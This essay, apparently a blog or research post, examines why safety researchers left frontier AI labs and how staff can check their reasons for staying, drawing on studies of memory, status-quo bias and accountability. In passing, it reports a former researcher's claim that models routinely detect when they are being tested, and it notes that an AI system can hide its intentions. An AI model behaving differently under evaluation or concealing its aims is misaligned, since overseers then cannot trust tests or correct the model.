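Jan Leike joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do alignment research. He led the Superalignment team with Sutskever and resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with the company's leaders for a long time before reaching a breaking point. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. By the end of May he had moved to Anthropic to do similar research.

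Leike had therefore changed his mind about OpenAI, but not about working at an AI company. His complaint about computing power is among the more credible claims by former staff, because people familiar with the team told *Fortune* much the same, though some of them may have been his colleagues. He ended his posts by telling OpenAI's remaining employees that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed, and that he was counting on them.

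Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier. He told Vox that he joined with substantial hope that the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and he left when he decided that this prediction had failed. Fortune (2024) reports his view that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had increasing influence over what they could publish. He later founded a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop.

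William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI and worked on the Superalignment team. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that he resigned because he didn't want to end up working for the "Titanic of AI". He had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Titanic or the Apollo programme, which prepared much better for things to go wrong. He later told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

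Saunders seems to have asked himself the question for years, so his account doesn't explain why his answer changed when it did. Leike describes a long disagreement, which explains why he was unhappy but also doesn't explain why he left when he did. Part of the reason may be the failed attempt to remove Altman, which left Leike's co-leader with little standing in the company.

### Finding a better position outside

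Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team. He joined in August 2023 after finishing a doctorate and left on 9 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He told colleagues in a letter that he had come to San Francisco wanting to contribute to AI safety. NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma* quotes him as saying "I've achieved what I wanted here". He had studied why AI models flatter their users, deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

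He also wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this as a hint that Anthropic doesn't act on its stated values. He may have meant that in part, but he wrote that he saw the same difficulty in himself and in society. He described no particular decision by the company, so outsiders can't learn much about Anthropic from the remark. He warned of peril from several connected crises, not just AI, and planned to take a degree in poetry and devote himself to "courageous speech", according to Elliott.

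Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) grouped Sharma with at least three other people who left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI around the same time, and concluded that key safety people were leaving over ethical concerns, though for varying reasons. That is only partly true of Sharma. He no longer found that the work fit his values, which reflects on his employer, but he had also finished what he came to do.

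Miles Brundage gave a more practical explanation for leaving OpenAI. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years there, most recently as senior adviser on AGI readiness, and the company disbanded his team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he thought OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI. But he also wrote in his newsletter, "I think I can be more effective externally", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. He wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, because he found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day.

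Brundage is one of the few people who named bias as a reason for leaving before he left. He still thought that working at OpenAI was a chance to have a great deal of impact, and that the company needed employees who cared about its mission. His leaving was consistent with those views because a policy adviser can do most of his work from outside, while a researcher who needs access to unreleased models often can't.

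Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Miles Brundage on AGI readiness, left OpenAI the month after he did. She had been there almost three and a half years. In her farewell message to colleagues, which Futurism describes, she said that she had always been driven by the mission of making AGI safe and beneficial, that changes over the previous year had unsettled her, and that she was leaving partly because of the loss of Brundage and his team. Influence inside a company depends partly on having allies there, so one resignation can make several others more sensible, even if nothing else about the company has changed.

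Joe Benton's reasons resemble Brundage's, though Benton was more worried. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and two weeks later published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He thinks competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He was careful not to single out Anthropic, but added that it was partly luck that the company had avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face.

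He describes his former colleagues' dilemma sympathetically. If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. He explains what he can do better from outside, without trying to refute the replaceability argument or saying that staying is wrong. He doubts that governments will restrain AI companies while nobody else can see what the companies are doing, since one of them could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. METR can help make frontier AI development visible by showing that independent checks are possible.

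This resolves the dilemma for Benton, but it works only for people whom an organisation like METR would hire. (Josh Engels, who did interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also moved there.) It also depends on the companies giving evaluators access. METR's access to Anthropic has improved since Benton wrote, which supports his choice, although he couldn't have been sure it would improve when he made that choice.

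### When a careful company no longer seemed enough

Jacob Coxon was not on the safety staff. He spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and announced his resignation on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. (Nolan gives the day as Monday, but Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, copied the posts the same evening, and the time stamp matches Tuesday night in the US.)

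He doesn't say in the thread why he joined either company, but he explains why other people stay. He wrote that many at OpenAI haven't deeply taken in what is at stake for civilisation. He thinks people at Anthropic have, but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and argued that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

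In the thread, Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In interviews over the next few days, he was more generous to Anthropic. He told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He said he didn't believe it was cutting corners on safety at present, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to.

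Coxon accepts part of the "better us" argument, that some companies are more careful than others. But he doubts that they will stay careful as they race, and he rejects the assumption that there is no alternative to racing. He thinks the Hugging Face attack made agreements between American labs more achievable, and he would consider a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told Axios that the combination of competitive pressure and models that are getting harder to monitor finally led him to quit, and he left the industry altogether. Models that detect they are being tested were once science fiction, he said, but had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

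Steven Adler had reached a similar position earlier. He left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of safety work there, and the following January he explained his decision, calling the race to AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025). He argued that even a lab that wants to act responsibly has to speed up when others cut corners to catch up. Anthropic starts from nearly the same facts but concludes that a careful company should compete.

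David Robinson objected to how OpenAI works day to day. He led transparency work on its safety team and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After three and a half years, he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. OpenAI's usual method is to release a product, look for problems and improve the safeguards. Robinson wrote that the company had thrived this way, but that the method guarantees occasional failures, and that these are getting bigger as the systems get more capable.

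Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. This testimony is useful because it is concrete and OpenAI could easily show if it were unrepresentative. The company instead replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had some evidence for this, since that same week it shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). But Robinson can accept that the tests sometimes stop a launch and still think that the people running them are in too much of a hurry.

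Robinson is also unusual in doubting his decision to leave. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought". But he said he and his colleagues were working so fast that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. He had been at OpenAI when Leike told its employees they could change the culture. More than two years later, he concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

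Robinson's account adds to the usual objections to working from inside. If he is right, a company can use up its safety staff's influence just by keeping them busy with the next launch, without silencing them or punishing them for speaking.

### Changing labs, and defending the people inside

Several of the best-known people who left went straight to another AI company. Leike joined Anthropic, Sutskever founded a company, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, joined Anthropic too, in August 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever and Schulman left to concentrate more on safe AI.

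Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said he wasn't leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. Leike had said nearly the opposite less than three months before. Both men had worked on alignment at OpenAI and went to the same rival. Their accounts may differ because Schulman was more polite, or because he was a cofounder and so got what he needed. Or Leike may have generalised from the team he ran, which had fallen out of favour.

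Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, defended his colleagues' sincerity. In *Openness on OpenAI* (Aaronson), he wrote that he had never found a room where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, and that everyone he met was "dead serious about the mission of getting AI right for humankind". He admitted that he had mostly met people interested in safety and thought it fair to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives. His account counts against the idea that safety is a pretence at these companies, but it doesn't contradict Coxon or Benton, who also think that their former colleagues mean well.

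### The patterns compared

Most people give more than one reason, so the table shows the one that seems to have mattered most in each account.

| Person | Safety staff? | What changed | View of having stayed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Yes | Trust in leaders failed | Worth it until a breaking point | Anthropic |
| Kokotajlo | Broadly (governance) | Trust in leaders failed | A reasonable hope that didn't come true | Forecasting nonprofit |
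| Saunders | Yes | Trust in leaders failed | Had doubts along the way | Spoke out publicly |
| Brundage | Broadly (policy) | Better position outside | Worth it, and still worth it for others | Independent policy work |
| Adler | Yes | Premise failed: a careful lab can stay careful in a race | No clear verdict | Independent writing |
| Sharma | Yes | Better position outside, after finishing what he came to do | Achieved his aims | Poetry degree |
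| Benton | Yes | Better position outside | No clear verdict | METR |
| Coxon | No | Premise failed: there is no alternative to racing | No clear verdict, but urges colleagues to reconsider | Left the industry |
| Robinson | Yes | Premise failed: a company can safely learn from its failures | Wonders if he should have stayed longer | Wrote in *The Atlantic* |
| Zarkesh | No | Saw his own reasoning differently | Thinks bias delayed his doubts | Wrote to former colleagues |

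Nobody in the table plainly says "I was wrong to stay". Zarkesh comes closest, but he wasn't on the safety staff. Coxon condemns what both his employers are doing and asks researchers whether they should keep their heads down, but he doesn't call his own three years of making models more capable a mistake.

Few former staff say they stayed for bad reasons. Their reasons may have been good at the time. Someone may have done useful safety work for years and then run out of useful things to do, as Sharma says he did. The facts also changed a good deal. For example, nobody could have resigned over the Hugging Face attack before July 2026. But if safety staff sometimes stay for bad reasons, as people in every other occupation do, at least a few of those who left should have realized that they had done so. The shortage of such admissions suggests either that those who left were unusually clear-sighted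 about their reasons or that people find it easier to admit that their employer changed than that they were mistaken.

When someone resigns because a premise failed, colleagues can check that premise for themselves, such as whether a careful lab stays careful in a race or whether the labs can reach an agreement. Lost trust is harder to pass on, since colleagues may judge the same people differently. Leike's colleagues had met the same executives and could reasonably have trusted them more than he did.

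### Memory and motive

All these people wrote after deciding to leave, and most of them wrote about events that were months or years old. In a 1989 review, the psychologist Michael Ross argued that people work out what they used to think by starting from what they think now and adjusting for how much they assume they have changed.

People usually assume that they haven't changed much. In one experiment by Ross and his colleagues, people who had just heard a persuasive message against frequent toothbrushing remembered brushing less often in the previous two weeks than people who had heard one in favour of it. Someone who now distrusts OpenAI's leaders may similarly remember having more doubts about them in 2022 than she actually had.

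People who expect to have changed can instead exaggerate the change. Michael Conway and Ross studied students who took a study skills course that did not improve their marks. Afterwards, the students remembered their old skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which let them believe the course had helped. Students still on the waiting list remembered their earlier ratings more accurately. A former employee who sees her resignation as an awakening, or says she discovered her own bias, could likewise remember herself as more naive or biased than she was.

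These effects should distort statements about recent events the least. Coxon posted on the day he resigned, and Benton wrote within a fortnight of leaving. The effects are most likely to distort people's reasons for joining, which several leavers don't give at all. Colleagues who want to know why people join an AI company would learn more from accounts written at the time, such as Carlsmith's.

People who leave a company also have a motive to think badly of it, as dissonance theory predicts. Coxon, for example, quit Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up money to speak out. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as publicly and rated below Anthropic. Criticising both companies went against his financial interest, which suggests that he meant what he said, but giving up money also gives him more need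 to justify leaving.

Coxon's comments on bias inside Anthropic are stronger evidence, because Zarkesh made much the same criticism two months after he did. Coxon told Axios in September that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. The two had worked at the company in different roles, but Zarkesh had talked to many people before making the criticism and had presumably read Coxon's comments.

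Few of the accounts are fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Campbell left partly because Brundage had, and Benton wrote when he did because of Coxon.

### The people who said nothing

Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months up to August 2024. Most didn't publish their reasons. Kokotajlo couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. Schulman, who left that August, publicly gave a different reason.

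An invented example shows how misleading the public record could be. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 70 still think their reasons for staying are good and 30 no longer do. In one year, 7 of the 70 leave for ordinary reasons, such as a new baby or a better offer, and 15 of the 30 also leave. If 1 of the 7 and 5 of the 15 write about it, five of the six published accounts will be critical, though only 30 percent of the staff felt that way. Journalists then filter the accounts further, and a departure for ordinary reasons doesn't get the attention that Coxon's post did, with more than 115 million views within about a day.

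Former staff who say nothing can also have criticisms. In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement forbade those who signed to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares at stake made up most of his family's wealth. After the article, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would release former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

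Until then, readers could learn almost nothing from an OpenAI employee's friendly or vague farewell, since a satisfied person and a furious one who wanted to keep her shares would have written much the same thing. Anthropic's old non-disparagement agreements may have had a similar effect. Even people who are free to speak may hold back to protect friends still at the company or to keep their chances of a job at another lab.

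Former staff who were contented don't bother to write about it, some who were unhappy couldn't, and nobody knows which group is larger. The published accounts could therefore make former staff seem either more or less unhappy than they were.

The law professor Peter Salib drew a stronger conclusion from the departures of 2024. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), he treated them as evidence in themselves that people who believed in the danger had given up on reducing it from inside OpenAI. This is a reasonable inference, because such people had good reason to stay if they thought they could make a difference. But Leike and Schulman left to do alignment research at Anthropic, a competitor. Their departures are evidence that they preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, and some evidence that they thought working inside an AI company was worthwhile.

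Staff who stay rarely explain their reasons at as much length as those who leave, because nobody asks them to. A fair comparison would require interviewing everyone who joined a safety team in a given year, including those still there, and using their own notes and messages from the time. Robinson hired a public relations firm before he published his essay, though he says the decision to speak was his alone. There is nothing wrong with getting help to deal with reporters, but colleagues who stayed had no such help in telling their side.

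## How to tell a sound reason from a defence

Someone can have good evidence for a belief and still hold it for bad reasons. Suppose a juror hears fingerprint evidence and a confession, but thinks the defendant is guilty because of his neck tattoo. Philosophers would say that the juror's belief has propositional justification, because he has good reasons for it, but lacks doxastic justification, because those reasons aren't why he believes it. The philosopher John Turri adds that using the right evidence isn't always enough. He imagines a juror who relies on the evidence, but thinks it proves guilt only because of how she reads her tea leaves. A safety researcher can likewise start from real facts about her company, but let her wish to stay determine how much weight she gives them.

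A researcher's argument for staying needs two checks. The first is whether its premises are true and support staying, which anyone can judge without knowing who made the argument. This check should come first, because people can reject a bad argument without explaining the psychology behind it. The second is whether the researcher would notice if the argument no longer held. She needs this check even when the argument is sound, because it may not be what keeps her at the company.

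### Five questions for someone who stays

The simplest question to ask a staff member is whether she would take the job today if she didn't already have it. People tend to prefer whatever they have now. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose between six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 percent preferred to keep their less reliable service and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

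Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks a change in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask whether a change in the opposite direction would be bad too. If she thinks it would, she should explain why things happen to be at their best now, because most possible positions aren't the best one. For example, a researcher may think it would be bad if fewer safety researchers worked at AI companies. If she also thinks it would be bad if more did, she needs a reason to think the present number is about right, given that nobody chose it. She can also apply the test to her own job by asking, if she wouldn't leave Anthropic for METR, whether she would leave METR for Anthropic.

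She may have a good answer. She knows her company's code and her colleagues trust her, and she would lose both by moving. Bostrom and Ord accept that the disruption of changing can justify staying put, as it may for Americans who still use miles and pounds. Their extended version of the test covers such cases and can be adapted to a job. Suppose a visa problem forces her out of the company for a year, she starts a good project at METR, and then the visa arrives. If she wouldn't go back, the disruption of moving was probably all that kept her at the company. The test is less decisive for very large changes, such as resigning. It may work better for smaller ones, such as changing how much of her week she spends on product launches.

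Another question is what she would have to see before she left. If her reason depends on facts about the company, some facts should count against it. They should also count in proportion. Suppose she is 60 percent sure that her company takes safety seriously, and says that a delayed release would make her 80 percent sure. If she thinks a delay has a 20 percent chance of happening, then a release that goes ahead on time should lower her confidence to 55 percent, because her possible future views have to average out at her present one:

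0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 55% = 60%

Someone who is reassured by every delay and unmoved by every punctual release is counting only half the evidence.

It is easy to answer this question with something that will never happen, such as the chief executive announcing that safety no longer matters. A useful exit condition has a real chance of being met, and is much more likely to be met if staying is a mistake. Some dangers allow no such condition, because an AI system that hides its intentions gives no warning. Carlsmith is unusual in having published any exit conditions, though his were clearer about his freedom to write than about the company's conduct.

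If she has written exit conditions before, she can check whether she kept or revised them once events met them. Suppose a fair-minded person would find good grounds for revising a third of the conditions that events had met, and someone determined to stay would revise nine-tenths. (These figures are invented.) One revision would be weak evidence that she is determined to stay, multiplying the odds by 2.7, but three separate revisions in a row would multiply them by about 20. This test gives an advantage to people who never wrote anything down, and someone who set her conditions badly when she was new and knew less can fail it unfairly.

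She can also ask whether her conclusion survives when she loses one of the reasons for it, as it did for most of Rotblat's colleagues. A decision can rest on several good reasons, so it may reasonably survive the loss of one, but she should then be less sure of it. If she was 80 percent sure she should stay, and then learns that her replacement would be just as careful, she might fall to 65 percent. If she is still at 80, either she never gave the replacement any weight or she has given more weight to something else without acknowledging it. She also needs to check whether a replacement would do the same harm as she does, as well as the same good.

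Finally, would she accept the same reason from an employee of a rival? An Anthropic researcher who hears someone at xAI say "I can do more from inside" may have several objections, and she should check whether they also apply to her. The companies differ, so she may be right to accept the reason at one and reject it at the other, but she should be able to name a difference that an outsider could check. Some reasons, such as "someone else would do my job", can be true at several companies at once, but "my company is the most careful" can be true at only one.

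### What reduces bias in experiments

The question about a rival's employee resembles a technique called considering the opposite. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested it in two experiments, one on how people judge research about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, the researchers told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

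People who already feel fair don't know what to do differently when told to be fair. Students in Linda Babcock's mock lawsuit had a more specific task, which was to list the weaknesses of their own case. Of the pairs who did this, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent in the control group.

Later results are less consistent. In an experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in Britain, a short prompt to consider the opposite reduced anchoring on irrelevant numbers. But a preregistered 2023 experiment found little evidence that the technique stopped people from seeking out agreeable information. It also didn't significantly reduce their tendency to judge agreeable evidence more favourably, which is what Lord and his colleagues had set out to correct. Teaching people about bias did no better. Telling them about social norms made them less selective about what they read,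 but no less biased in how they judged it. A researcher should probably still try considering the opposite, since it takes little effort, but she shouldn't assume it has made her unbiased.

Longer training may help a little. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave about 40 minutes of training to students of risk and to analysts who assess national risks for a European government. The training included an exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups then did better on questions that tested whether they looked only for confirming evidence. But there was no untrained group to compare them with, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even after training, the analysts showed confirmation bias on more than a third of the questions, and they still thought they were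 less biased than the average person.

Having to explain oneself to somebody else can help or do harm, depending on when it happens. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to defend their opinions to another participant, and some of those knew whether that person was liberal or conservative. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and half afterwards. The researchers scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for how far people recognised different sides of an issue and connected them.

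| Whom they expected to answer to | Thoughts written before giving an opinion | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought about the issues in the most complex way when they hadn't yet given an opinion and couldn't guess what the person they expected to talk to wanted to hear. Once they had given an opinion, expecting to defend it made their thinking simpler. People who learned the other person's views before giving their own shifted their own towards those views. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, they averaged 5.49 when they expected to talk to a liberal and 4.37 when they expected to talk to a conservative.

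A complex opinion can still be wrong, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's judgement improved. But Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reached a similar conclusion in their 1999 review of the wider research. They found that accountability helps most when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and which cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. These conditions are hard to meet, and one researcher in the field told The Atlantic that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

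This means that when safety staff post publicly about why they are staying, it is too late to improve their judgement much, however useful the post is to readers. Arguing with hostile critics afterwards may make their judgement worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A campaigner who demands that a researcher justify herself every week could therefore make her more likely to stay. The researcher would do better to send a draft of her reasoning, before she decides, to someone knowledgeable whose opinion she can't predict.

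The remaining technique is to judge the evidence before knowing which side one is on. In Babcock's first experiment with the lawsuit, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle when people knew their side before reading the case, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same effect, but it was substantially smaller.

Someone thinking of applying to a company can write down her view of it before it makes her an offer. An employee can't forget where she works, but she can ask a friend to describe her company's decisions and a rival's without the names. She can then judge how serious each one is. This works only for decisions she hasn't already heard about, so the friend may have to use old or obscure ones.

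### Practical measures and what they cost

These techniques help someone think, but they don't make it easier to leave. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023; substantially updated August 2024) gives advice on that decision. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some safety, governance and security jobs at these companies are among the most valuable anywhere, but it advises people to avoid most other roles unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company succeed. Its rule of thumb is not to do work whose main effects include speeding up the arrival of transformative AI, though it allows exceptions.

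It recommends that people who take a job stay in touch with the wider safety community, pay attention to the effects of their work, and be ready to quit. It also warns them to watch for changes in their role, because companies have reportedly suggested other jobs to people who applied to work on reducing catastrophic risks. It says colleagues will mostly be honest about the company's good effects, but work there partly because they believe in the company. It therefore advises looking for actions that require a sacrifice, such as large expenditures, and giving less weight to what a company and its staff say.

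The advice draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours regards as experts. It isn't wholly independent of the AI companies. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky cofounded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours also doesn't show that people who follow its suggestions make better decisions, and each suggestion has drawbacks.

Being able to afford to leave is the easiest safeguard to arrange. In the 2023 version of its advice, 80,000 Hours suggested that people in any career try to save enough to live on for 6 to 12 months. Someone who spends $8,000 a month would need $48,000 to $96,000, which a well-paid researcher could save within a year. It is harder to keep spending only $8,000 a month once she earns half a million dollars a year, which mostly means not buying a house. Savings won't help much if she mainly fears losing her work visa or most of her friends.

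Equity is more expensive to deal with. She can refuse it, which removes her stake in the share price but could cost her millions of dollars. She can also sell shares on dates fixed in advance, which reduces her stake as soon as the company allows sales, or pledge them to charity. One reader of the advice suggested giving away at least the difference between a lab salary and what a safety job elsewhere would pay. Unlike pledged shares, a fixed cash gift doesn't lose value when the company delays a release. It also lets her find out whether she would still want the job on an ordinary salary, though she would still have the job's prestige and colleagues she likes.

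80,000 Hours' strongest recommendation is to talk regularly with informed critics. It also advises people to keep friends outside the company and to avoid talking only to people who depend on the company's success. This is sensible, but in the accountability experiment people moved towards the views of whoever they expected to talk to, so a researcher who talks to both colleagues and campaigners may simply agree with each in turn. She could write down her own view before each conversation, although that would commit her to it. Talking to several people who disagree with one another is probably better. She will also have to leave out anything confidential, which may be what she most needs to discuss.

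Confidentiality is an even bigger problem for written exit conditions. A friend who holds the list can ask every six months whether anything on it has happened, but usually can't check the answer. A colleague could check, but is under many of the same pressures. It may be best to include some conditions that will be publicly visible, such as a release without a published safety report, and to trust the researcher to be honest about the others. She also risks leaving over an event that turns out to matter less than she expected. To reduce that risk, she can agree to resign after a condition is met unless she explains in writing, within a month, why she should stay.

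80,000 Hours tells people to ask themselves "constantly" whether they could switch jobs, but it also lists the stress of repeatedly assessing one's role as a disadvantage of working at a lab. Reviewing the decision on fixed dates seems better. Someone who reconsiders her career every evening will be miserable, and will eventually do it when she is too tired to think clearly.

### Three exit conditions

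Suppose a safety researcher called Ruth joins a frontier AI company and gives a friend a list of three events that would make her leave:

1. The company releases a major model before finishing the safety tests it promised to run.
2. She spends six months mostly on work that speeds up products.
3. A manager tells her to keep a safety finding from outside evaluators.

Ruth writes next to the first that it would show the tests don't really constrain releases. Two years later, the company releases a model nine days before its sabotage tests finish, and she finds a reason to stay.

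Whether this is an honest update depends largely on the reason. Suppose that before the release she was 70 percent sure that the tests constrained the company. She thought an early release had a 10 percent chance of happening within two years if they did, and a 60 percent chance if they didn't. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should now fall to:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%

She then learns that the safety team itself recommended the early release, because the unfinished tests repeated ones it had already run on a nearly identical model. Suppose she would expect to find this half the time if the tests really constrained releases, but only a tenth of the time if they didn't. Her confidence should rise again, to:

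(0.07 × 0.5) / (0.07 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.1) = 66%

The event she named turned out to be a poor sign of what she was worried about, so her situation is almost the same as before and she can reasonably stay.

Suppose instead her reason is that her new project is going well and nobody else could run it. This may be true, but it is just as likely whether or not the tests constrain releases, so her confidence should stay at 28 percent. She could still stay honestly if she told her friend, "I no longer think the tests hold the company back, but this project is worth it." Her reason becomes a defence if she uses it to stop thinking about the release and keeps telling recruits that the tests hold the company back.

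Other details would help the friend to judge.

| | Suggests an honest update | Suggests a defence |
|---|---|---|
| When she learned the new fact | After writing the list | Before, so the list already allowed for it |
| How she looked into the release | She also asked people who had opposed it | She stopped at the first reassuring answer |
| What happened to her confidence | It fell, then partly recovered | It never moved |
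| What replaced the old condition | An equally strict one | A vaguer one, or nothing |
| When she told her friend | Before deciding | After deciding |

None of these proves anything alone. Ruth may have known about rivals' recklessness when she wrote the list but not thought it through. Someone clever could also arrange to look good on every row. But that would take some effort, and the friend could compare Ruth's story with a written record.

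### The colleague who quit

Suppose Ruth's colleague Colin resigns over the same release and joins a campaign group. He says the release proved that the tests were for show. He may be right to leave, but the questions for Ruth apply to him too.

He can ask himself whether he would turn down an offer from the company today if he had never worked there. If he would accept the offer but won't go back, pride or the cost of moving may explain the difference. He can also ask what would make him think that leaving was a mistake. If he can't name anything, his view of the company doesn't depend on what it does. He could have written down conditions for returning when he left, such as the company giving outside evaluators access and delaying a release on their advice. If both happen and he decides that the evaluators must have been too friendly, he has revised his conditions just as Ruth revised hers,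 and his reason needs the same examination.

He should also ask whether he would accept the same argument from someone leaving an organisation he likes. If an employee of the campaign group resigned because it had published one report before finishing its checks, Colin might want to know who had approved the report and whether the missing checks mattered.

Colin is less able than Ruth to answer some of these questions because he no longer sees internal documents. He may never hear that the safety team recommended the release, and nobody can blame him for not considering something he doesn't know. If Ruth is allowed to tell him and he accepts her figures, his confidence in the tests should rise to 66 percent as well. He should then stop using that release as his proof, but he needn't ask for his job back, since he may be doing more good where he is.
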